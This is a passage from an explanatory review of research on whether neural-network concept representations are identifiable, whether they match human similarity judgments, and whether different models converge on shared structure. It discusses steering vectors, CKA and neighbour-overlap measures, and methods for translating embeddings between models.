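They also compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words using small units of meaning called sememes. They compared the words each sememe applies to with the words that activate each atom. Only about 1 percent of 2,135 sememes matched a single atom almost completely, and most needed more than six atoms from various layers. The team therefore warns that changing one atom may affect only part of a concept, or several concepts at once. Combinations matched much better than single atoms, partly because the search added an atom only if it improved the match. Running the same search on made-up groups of words would show how much of the improvement comes from the search.

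### Rescaling without changing predictions

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, the angles in it might be arbitrary, because a hidden layer can be rescaled much as a language model's final states can. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the next layer divides its first weight by three, its output stays the same. For example, a neuron with weights (6, 2) gets 6 + 2 = 8 from (1, 1), and one with weights (2, 2) gets the same sum from (3, 1). The two networks make identical predictions for every input, but the same two items look unrelated in one and similar in the other. The same argument works for any linear map that the next layer can undo. Statisticians call a quantity "not identifiable" when data cannot determine which of its possible values is correct.

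*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that this freedom can make cosines arbitrary in models that predict data from products of two sets of embeddings. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, and that requiring embeddings to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale. Scaling them to length 1 after training would not help, since it leaves the cosines at 0 and 0.8.

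*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that stay the same under changes of coordinates, such as linear readability and the dot product of a probe's weights with a difference of means. For example, tripling a coordinate triples the corresponding entry of the difference and divides the probe's weight by three, so the dot product stays the same, but the cosine between the two vectors can change.

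### What training does fix

Training does limit this freedom. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a large family of models, ideal training determines the representations up to a linear map. The argument is short for language models. The probability of a token t depends on how much its score, u_t · h for the final state h, differs from the scores of other tokens. If two models always give the same probabilities, then for every token t and a fixed reference token 0,

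(u_t − u₀) · h = (u′_t − u′₀) · h′

where the primes mark the second model. With as many tokens as the state has dimensions, one can stack these equations as Lh = L′h′. If the tokens are varied enough for L to have an inverse, h = L⁻¹L′h′, and one fixed matrix converts all the states of one model into those of the other. *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models of different dimensions and to tokens that are not varied enough.

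Ideal training thus fixes whether a concept is linearly readable from the final state, but not the angles between concepts. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a stronger result for earlier layers. If the layers that follow hardly distort distances, the representation is fixed up to rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve angles once the data are centred. The possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L here measures the distortion. A distortion of 1 percent already gives a factor of 0.14.

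Real models do not reach the ideal. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that two language models can have very different representations even when their next-token probabilities are close by the usual measure.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

A related problem arises when researchers infer a concept's direction from the effect of steering. If the third coordinate of an activation has no effect on later layers, adding (1, 0, 0) and adding (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, although the cosine between these vectors is only 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the output is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so researchers cannot tell from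 the output which of them represents the concept. The proof requires such a v₀ to exist, which is not guaranteed because models have more tokens than dimensions, but there is evidence that many directions have little influence on the output.

The experiments used two models and five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector hardly changed the traits in the output. The experiments also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the main direction of variation in the activations. The cosine between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

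This second result is weaker than it looks, because two vectors that both fail to change a trait would also count as equivalent. Two directions with a cosine of −0.54 point largely in opposite ways, so if both had strong effects, those effects should be opposite. The theoretical argument still holds that successful steering cannot single out one direction. This does not imply that extraction is unreliable, since computing a difference of means from the same texts gives the same result every time.

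### Stable vectors for the wrong concept

Repeating an extraction averages out random variation, but it cannot correct an error that every run shares. In Freiesleben's pictures, only the basketballs are orange, so every random seed may yield a direction for orange instead of basketballs. Agreement between such runs shows only that the pictures and the method tend to produce that direction.

Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable if training always leads to the same result, and structurally identifiable if that result matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Structural identifiability requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Choi and colleagues used artificial data, where the true directions are known, and found that agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the truth, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for their strengths. But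 those data were built as sparse sums, as the methods assume, and nobody knows how closely real activations fit that assumption.

A direction that doesn't reappear across runs can still represent the right concept. Rare features reappear less often, and a requirement may concern something rare, such as a particular poison. Whoever writes the requirement could keep the term fixed by storing one vector together with the exact model it came from, even if no other run produced that vector. The vector would then need to pass tests on examples of the poison, since agreement between runs could not support it.

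## How closely do embeddings match the concepts people have?

Embeddings could be the same in every training run and still group things in a way that no person does. Researchers cannot record a person's concept of a dog as they record a network's activations, so they mostly ask people which things are similar and compare the answers with the similarities between embeddings. Agreement between the two is usually called representational alignment.

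### Ratings and odd ones out

The simplest method is to ask people to rate the similarity of pairs of words or pictures on a scale, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. In a multi-arrangement task, people arrange pictures on a screen so that the distances between them reflect how similar they are. In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one least like the other two, which requires no scale.

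The largest set of odd-one-out answers uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.

A model's embeddings can supply answers too. One computes the cosine similarity of each pair, and the item outside the closest pair is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, use a suit, a flamingo and a car as an example. Suppose each embedding has one entry for being man-made and one for elegance, and that the suit is (0.6, 0.8), the flamingo (0, 1) and the car (1, 0). The cosines are 0.8 for suit and flamingo, 0.6 for suit and car, and 0 for flamingo and car, so the car is the odd one out. One can also turn the similarities into probabilities:

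p(suit and flamingo belong together) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.6 + e^0) = 0.44

The other two pairs get 0.36 and 0.20.

People also disagree about such triplets. If 11 of 25 people pick the car, 9 the flamingo and 5 the suit, no single answer can match more than 44 percent of them. Martin Hebart and colleagues, who collected the THINGS answers, asked 25 people about each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that even a perfect model would match only about 67 percent of individual answers. Guessing matches 33 percent, so a model that scores 60 percent achieves almost four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

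### Dimensions inferred from people's choices

Researchers can also derive an embedding directly from people's answers, without using a network that processes pictures. VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. It adjusts these until the formula above, with dot products in place of cosines, makes people's choices as probable as possible. It estimates a mean and a margin of uncertainty for each number, starting from the assumption that most numbers are close to zero while the rest may be fairly large. It drops a dimension if five or fewer objects have a value clearly above zero on it, and it stops when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data.

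Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so people's choices alone do not determine the axes. Ruling out negative numbers and favouring zeros excludes most rotations, and the remaining axes tend to be ones people can name. In THINGS, some correspond to a category such as food, and others to a function, a material or a colour.

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran VICE, which learns dimensions from people's judgments, from 20 random starting points. It found 44 dimensions on average, and 87 percent of them matched dimensions in the other runs with a correlation above 0.8. An earlier method, SPoSE, needed 52 dimensions, of which 81 percent matched. VICE predicted 63.8 percent of people's answers, close to the most any model could predict. For 2,372 adjectives it found 21 dimensions, and 77 percent of these recurred. When Paulo and Belrose compared two runs of sparse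 autoencoders, a much smaller share recurred, but their autoencoders had tens of thousands of dimensions and VICE has only a few dozen. VICE cannot place a new object until people have judged it.

### What vision models share with people

In the first large comparison with vision models, *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy at labelling photographs hardly predicted how well it matched people's choices (the correlation was 0.10). Its size and architecture made practically no difference. The training data and objective mattered much more, and models trained on captioned pictures or on very large, varied collections did best.

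The team also learned a linear map for each model from part of the human data and tested it on objects left out of the training. This raised the best models' scores to between 60 and 61.5 percent. The same maps improved the match with two sets of multi-arrangement data, so they had not just adapted to one task. In the example, a map that doubles the man-made entry turns the suit into (1.2, 0.8). Its cosine with the car rises to 0.83, its cosine with the flamingo falls to 0.55, and the flamingo becomes the odd one out. Such a map cannot add information about the pictures, so the models must already have contained much of the information people use but weighted it differently. The match was good for food and animals but poor for sports equipment and royal objects. The models trained on captions scored about the same, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images,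 so the team doubted that more data would close the gap.

A score does not show whether a model and a person agree for the same reasons. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) treated the image classifier VGG-16 as a participant. They computed its answers to 20 million triplets, then used VICE to derive dimensions from its answers and from people's. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged most of the human ones to be about meaning, such as "food-related". The network had more dimensions that were visual, such as "round", or that mixed the two, such as "green and organic". Four other networks had a similar visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP.

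The best-matched dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, but even these could differ in content. The network's animal dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network and the people gave the same answer but relied on different dimensions. Common interpretability tools, such as heatmaps and pictures generated to maximise a dimension, had made the network's dimensions look consistent with their names. Mahner and colleagues saw the discrepancies only when they compared the network with people.

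### Definitions, neurons and concreteness in language models

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models definitions instead of words, because a word such as "bat" can express several concepts. The prompt listed some definitions with their words, then a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word. The researchers took the model's internal representation of the definition as its representation of the concept. Given 24 examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model named 89 percent of the THINGS objects correctly.

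Similarities between these representations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs in the SimLex-999 dataset. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.46. On the THINGS triplets, the Llama model matched 52.4 percent of human choices, a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. Its errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture, which is understandable, since the people had seen pictures and the model had been given only definitions.

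Xu and colleagues also tested particular qualities, such as an animal's speed or size. For 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a quality, the model's representations predicted people's average ratings with a correlation above 0.5. The weakest result was for the age of clothing. However, the prompts were designed to bring out these representations, and models do not necessarily use them when writing ordinary text.

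The choice of what to measure inside a model can matter more than the choice of model. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared concepts by dividing the number of expert neurons that two concepts share by the number that belong to either, so two sets of 100 neurons with 60 in common score 60/140, or 0.43. In a model with 12 billion parameters, these scores correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs, close to people's agreement with one another, which was 0.84. The correlation for cosines between embeddings of single words never exceeded 0.25.

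This is weaker evidence for neurons over embeddings than it looks, because the two methods had different inputs. Each neuron set came from 400 sentences about a concept, while each embedding came from one word without any context. When the team compared the neurons' precision scores by cosine similarity, without a cut-off, the correlation with people was about the same as with the neuron sets. A list of such scores is itself a vector, so the advantage may come from the sentences.

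High agreement can also result from a single coarse distinction. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) had 40 German speakers judge triplets of 40 nouns that were similar in topic but ranged from concrete to abstract. The similarities implied by their choices correlated at 0.51 with those of FastText vectors and at 0.37 with those of BERT, a language model. The match fell substantially when the researchers removed from the vectors whatever a linear model could predict from concreteness, but not when they did the same for word frequency or word length. The result may be partly due to the choice of nouns, which varied in concreteness by design, and the study used only older models and their vectors for isolated words. Still, two systems that both separate concrete words from abstract ones will show some agreement, even if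 they represent an abstract concept such as justice differently.

Language models can also be given the triplets as questions. Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 open-weight models which of two things was more like a third, and derived an embedding for each model from its 35,000 answers. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a match with the human embedding. Larger models matched better on average, but size had no significant effect after controlling for other properties, such as the width of the layers. Models also trained on images matched people slightly worse after the same controls, but there were few such models. Instruction training may help partly because it makes models better at answering questions, which would improve the derived embedding even if the activations had not changed. The same caution applies to work by Du and colleagues, described in *The Representational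 Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). They used answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision to derive 66 dimensions for each model, many of them easy to name, and found strong agreement with the human dimensions.

### Bringing the spaces together on purpose

If embeddings do not match human concepts well enough, one can try to change them, which Kaj_Sotala (2015) proposed in *Concept Safety* as a way to make AI systems safer. An earlier paper had considered telling an AI to stay inside "this lead box here" and pointed out how hard it is to define the box rigorously. Sotala suggested that there may be a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, in which case people and machines might arrive at similar concepts through different mechanisms. In the comments, Sotala added that this would require the same organisation to be best for both brain cells and digital computers, and the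 human brain to have come close to it. Sotala doubted that the brain had done so for recent human activities such as abstract mathematics.

The post also proposed a test and a training method. The test is to record a person's brain activity and an AI's activations for the same concepts, fit a map between the two, and check whether it also works for other concepts. The training method would require that a classifier trained on human brain recordings also recognise the concepts in the AI's activations. Xu and colleagues have since done something close to the test. They fitted a linear model that used Llama's representations of definitions to predict people's brain activity while they looked at pictures of the defined objects. It succeeded in large parts of the visual cortex. In early visual areas, an embedding derived from human similarity judgments explained more of the activity than Llama's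 representations did, which is consistent with the model's errors about colour and texture.

Retraining has mostly used people's choices, which are cheaper to collect than brain recordings. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) developed a method called AligNet in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, and Google DeepMind (2025) later announced its publication in *Nature*. The team first fitted a map from a large vision model's embeddings to the THINGS answers, accounting for how much people disagreed. The resulting "teacher" matched 61.7 percent of the answers. The team then used it to judge many triplets of other photographs and trained several vision models to reproduce those judgments.

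To test the results, the researchers collected new human answers to three kinds of triplets. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's answer 36 to 57 percent of the time, and the retrained models 66 to 69 percent. Individual people agreed with one another 62 percent of the time, but a model can exceed that figure when it is compared with the majority. On fine distinctions within a category, the retrained models reached 59 to 63 percent. One of the original models placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, and retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals. The retrained models were also less certain on the triplets that took people longer to answer, a pattern the original models barely showed.

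Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks, improving results in 32 of 40 cases when the models had to learn a class from one labelled picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced, did about as well on the human triplets as the better original vision models, and clearly worse than the retrained ones. The method can pass the teacher's mistakes on to the retrained models, because people never saw most of the triplets in the training data. The new human answers guard against this, but only for the kinds of objects they include.

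The work closest to Sotala's original concern is about values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether an agent with human-like similarities learns what people approve of faster and with fewer harmful mistakes. Suppose a person has given scores of −2 to stealing a bicycle and −1 to stealing sweets, with 0 as neutral, and the agent has to predict the score for opening someone else's parcel. If the new action has the same similarity s to both known ones, and these have similarity t to each other, one form of their prediction rule is

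predicted score = s (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known scores. With s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the prediction is 0.6 × (−3) / 1.5 = −1.2. An agent for which s is only 0.1 predicts −0.2 and may well try the action. An equally large error in t, with 0 in place of 0.5, gives −1.8, which is less far from −1.2. In general, too, they found that errors about how new actions relate to familiar ones do more damage than errors about how the familiar ones relate to each other.

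For the experiment, people scored 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and judged how similar the actions were. Each agent used the similarities from one language model, learned from feedback on 25 actions, and then chose among the other 25. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the higher its agent scored and the fewer immoral actions it took, both while learning and afterwards. This held for all ten qualities tested, including honesty and fairness, except how difficult an action is, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions.

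The language models differed in many ways besides their match with people, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the match caused the improvement. Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which they corrupted the similarities, and the agents got worse, as expected. But they had computed the correct similarities from the moral scores, which nearly guarantees that correct similarities help. In a more informative control, the reward was the number of characters in a description, and human similarities were no longer the best to have. The benefit therefore depends on what the agent has to learn.

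### Whose concepts?

All of these studies compare models with a particular group of people, usually with the group's average. The VICE dimensions for THINGS are based on data from online workers in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues also used English-speaking Americans. VICE assumes that everyone in the group has the same representation. Its developers acknowledge that a chef may classify food differently from other people, and that a linguist probably has a more complex representation of adjectives.

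The ceiling on accuracy does not reveal such differences. Given the triplet tomato, apple and onion, a botanist may pick the onion as the odd one out because the others are fruits, while a cook may pick the apple because the others go into a sauce. If 60 percent of the participants think like cooks, the ceiling for this triplet is 60 percent, and a model that always answers like a cook reaches it while disagreeing with every botanist. The ceiling would be the same if everyone had the same concepts and picked the apple at random 60 percent of the time. Counting different people's answers to a triplet is not enough to distinguish the two cases, but asking the same people repeatedly could.

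Experience also affects concepts. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth learn about colour largely by inference, and that their knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. A language model that is poor at colour might therefore match some people better than others. The effect of language is less clear. THINGS contains only objects with English names, so it cannot be used to find concepts that English lacks. Sotala described a system that placed English and Chinese words in one space by moving known translations together. Other translations then also ended up close to each other. This suggests that much of the structure is common to both languages, but it does not show that any word and its translation cover exactly the same things.

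Even one person's similarities change with the situation. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. A fixed embedding paired the cart with the canoe, as vehicles, and left out the dog. With a picture of a deer as context, people left out the canoe. The researchers made the similarity of two images depend on a context image c:

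s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of the two images, and the matrix A_c gives more weight to some directions and less to others. Here the deer gives more weight to whatever animals have in common. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percent over a model without context, including for models that AligNet had already retrained. The improvement is partly a result of the data. Participants had originally picked the two pictures most similar to a central one, and Born and colleagues turned these choices into triplets, so the central picture was bound to matter. But the example does show that a single table of similarities cannot describe how people use a concept in every situation.

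### From similarities to definitions

A formal term needs a boundary, and similarities do not supply one. Two people could agree on every distance between dogs, wolves and their hybrids and still disagree about which hybrids are dogs. The AligNet study contains evidence that a model can learn the boundaries of its classes without learning how people relate those classes to one another. Before retraining, an image classifier called ViT-B matched people on more than 80 percent of the triplets designed to test the boundaries between classes, but on only 36 percent of triplets from broadly different categories, barely better than guessing. A model that matched people's similarity judgments but not their boundaries would do well in most of the studies described here and could still apply a word to the wrong things.

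Similarities also don't determine which end of a scale is which. A model might place four actions on a line, with theft at −2, an insult at −1, a gift at 1 and a rescue at 2. Reversing all the signs changes none of the distances, so the reversed model would answer every triplet the same way. But if harm were defined as anything below zero, the reversed model would classify gifts and rescues as harmful. A few scored examples, like those the agents learned from in the experiment on values, would supply the missing direction.

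## Do different models represent concepts in the same way?

A specification may have to outlast the model it was written for. AI companies replace their models often, and a vector for "harm" from one model has no set meaning in the next, which may have a different number of dimensions. If different models arranged concepts in the same way, one could work out where the old vector belongs in the new model's space. Otherwise, someone would have to extract and test a new vector for "harm" after every replacement.

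### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from different kinds of input such as pictures and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reasoned that pictures and text both come from the same world, so models that learn enough about either should end up with the same structure.

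The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then compared how the two models arranged the items. Such comparisons work even if the models have different numbers of dimensions, because they use only the relations between items within each model.

One kind of measure, neighbour overlap, looks at the items closest to each item. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B, the score for n items is

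overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

An item scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The other kind compares the whole arrangement. The most common measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA). One subtracts the average embedding in each model and computes the dot product of every pair of items, which gives a table K for each model. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long vectors:

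CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (|K_A| |K_B|)

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can disagree. Suppose each model places its items on a line, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. Model A puts robin and goose at 0 and 1, hammer and saw at 10 and 11, and apple and plum at 20 and 21. Model B swaps the positions of the tools and the fruit. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is 0.25.

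CKA can also be high when two models disagree about which items are most alike. Suppose both models put four birds at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and four tools at 100, 101, 103 and 104. In model A the robin is next to the goose and the wren next to the swan, while in model B the robin is next to the wren and the goose next to the swan. If the tools also pair up differently in the same way, every item has a different nearest neighbour in each model. CKA is still above 0.99 because it depends mostly on the large gap between birds and tools, which is the same in both models.

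Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbour overlap with k = 10, and found that it increased with the language model's capability. But the scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one pair of models, compared with about 0.01 for chance.

### Correcting for size

Larger models can also get higher scores without agreeing more, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One reason is that when embeddings have many more dimensions than there are items, unrelated items are all nearly perpendicular, so the only large entries in each table are the products of items with themselves. Two such tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common. The chance level of CKA therefore grows with the number of dimensions, while that of neighbour overlap is always k/(n − 1). The other reason is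 that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high one.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold τ the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceeded. The calibrated score is

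s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

so a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

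Koepke and colleagues then showed that this local agreement is quite coarse. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a collection of millions, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when they let k, the number of neighbours compared, grow to 1 percent of the collection, which tests for broad categories. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

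Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed much better, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, but between a third and two thirds of the neighbours still differed. These figures are more relevant to a specification because a new model will often process the same kind of input as the old one.

### Structure, distances and an open question

CKA compares the whole arrangement of items and depends on the distances between them, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only the order of those distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After calibration,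 this score also rose with the models' capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.97.

They then required the models to agree on distances too, by giving each shared link or neighbour the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and τ here sets how strict the test is. If the distances differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 percent of its original value, and the tree score did almost the same. Some decline is inevitable with a stricter test. It is more informative that the rise with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

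In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged both results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They proved that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they tested, such links made up about 88 percent of those two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1 and gives little information about global structure.

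They object to how the calibration handles the search for the best layers. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.27, so the large model now scores lower even though its best layers match better. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation hardly changed. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend did not reverse in any of the four families they studied.

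Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The new evidence is too weak to establish it, since LLaMA-1 and one other model family had only three sizes each. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the embeddings. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing models. Without this step, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family changed from 0.84 to −0.92, so even the local trend is less certain than it seemed.

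Shi and colleagues also tested whether two models might order all distances the same way and differ only because one stretches large distances more than the other. This would keep each item's neighbours the same but could still lower CKA. Allowing for any such stretching explained only about 0.1 percent more of the difference between vision and language models than simple rescaling and shifting did, so the models differ in which items they place further apart.

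### What the models have in common

Some of the similarity between models does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. The models share a basic design, and even with random weights they process the same texts in similar ways. The CKA scores were not calibrated, and with only 800 problems the width effect probably raised them, but that effect would not explain the difference in neighbour overlap. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same concepts unless untrained models score lower.

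Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of what trained models do share. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and write the embedding of an item x as

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

Here z is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes x has, m lists the attributes' strengths, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. Only z is the same for every model. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two items is roughly the sum, over the attributes they share, of the products of their strengths. Suppose dogs share three attributes with wolves and none with hammers. In a model where all strengths are 1, dog and wolf have a similarity of 3. In a model with strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5, it is 5.25. Dog and hammer have a similarity of 0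 in both models, so wolf is closer to dog than hammer is in both. This would explain why models agree more on which items are neighbours than on the distances between them.

Their experiments support the account. Features from sparse autoencoders often agreed more across models than the embeddings they came from, and subtracting the average embedding consistently improved agreement. Language models and text embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The results are consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. This would make specifications about rare things less reliable.

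Agreement between two models also doesn't determine what their shared structure represents, because the disjunction problem remains when both respond to the same things. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

### Carrying a vector to another model

Even if two models arrange concepts similarly, researchers still have to translate between their coordinates. They usually run the same inputs through both models and fit a linear map to the pairs of embeddings, as in the map from ResNet18 to CLIP. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* also describes Procrustes analysis, which usually allows only rotations and reflections. These preserve every angle, so the method works well only if the two spaces already have nearly the same shape.

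The right way to translate a concept vector from one model to another depends on how it was obtained. If h′ = Mh, a difference of means v becomes Mv, but a probe's weights w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. If M triples a coordinate, the probe's weight for that coordinate is divided by three, as in the earlier rescaling example. Using M for the probe as well would multiply that coordinate's part of the reading by nine. If M has no inverse, for example because the models have different dimensions, one can fit a map from the new model back to the old one and apply the original probe to the translated activations.

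Errors can accumulate when embeddings are translated through several versions of a model. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) tests this on three versions of TESSERA, a model that embeds satellite observations of places on Earth. When small neural networks translated embeddings from version 1 to version 2, going through version 1.1 gave a squared error about 50 percent higher than translating directly. It would be safer to keep the original inputs and fit a new map from the first model to each new version.

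Luca Moschella and colleagues found a way to compare models without fitting a map between them. Their method, called relative representations, describes each item by its cosine similarity to a shared set of items, called anchors. Suppose the anchors "dog" and "hammer" are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "wolf" is at (0.8, 0.6). The cosines of "wolf" with the anchors are 0.8 and 0.6. If another model rotates everything by 90 degrees, the coordinates change but the cosines don't, so "wolf" has the same relative representation in both models. But if the other model triples the first coordinate, the cosines become 0.97 and 0.24. The method therefore depends on models agreeing about angles, and there is weaker evidence that they do than that they share neighbours.

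Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's embeddings. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained adapter in between, and check whether the combination still performs its task. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stitched together models that predict how a scene will change after an action, such as pushing an object, and trained only the adapters. Several pairs of good models could still plan successfully after stitching, with a limited loss of performance.

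This is better evidence of a shared function than a similarity score, because later layers have to use what they receive. However, the result may partly reflect the adapter, since a sufficiently powerful one could learn to construct whatever the later layers need. Architecture also mattered in the comparison of neighbours, where models with transformer image encoders became more alike during training, while the one with an older convolutional encoder, ResNet, stayed different. The ResNet model also planned poorly on some tasks, succeeding at pushing an object 26 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the best model.

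### Translation without paired examples

All these methods need some inputs that both models have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that translation is sometimes possible without any, because the shape of a space can be enough to identify its parts. For example, if three towns are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart, one can name them on an unlabelled map from the distances alone, though this would not work if all three distances were equal.

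Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts. A small network for each model converts its embeddings into a common space, a shared network processes them, and another small network converts the result into either model's space. Training combines several requirements:

- Other networks, called discriminators, try to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
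- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own model should stay nearly the same, and so should one that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

A translator that swapped dogs and wolves in both directions would still return every embedding to its starting point, so a round trip to the other model is not a sufficient test alone. In one test, the full method ranked the correct match first for 91 percent of texts. Removing either the round trip or the preservation of dot products reduced this to about zero.

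Jha and colleagues tested the method on five text models with new texts of the same kind. The correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translation 82 to 100 percent of the time. Some models were so similar that their embeddings matched without translation, but the method also worked for models with little initial resemblance. Jha and colleagues regard this as evidence for a "strong" Platonic hypothesis, which holds that models with the same objective and kind of input share a structure that one can learn without paired examples.

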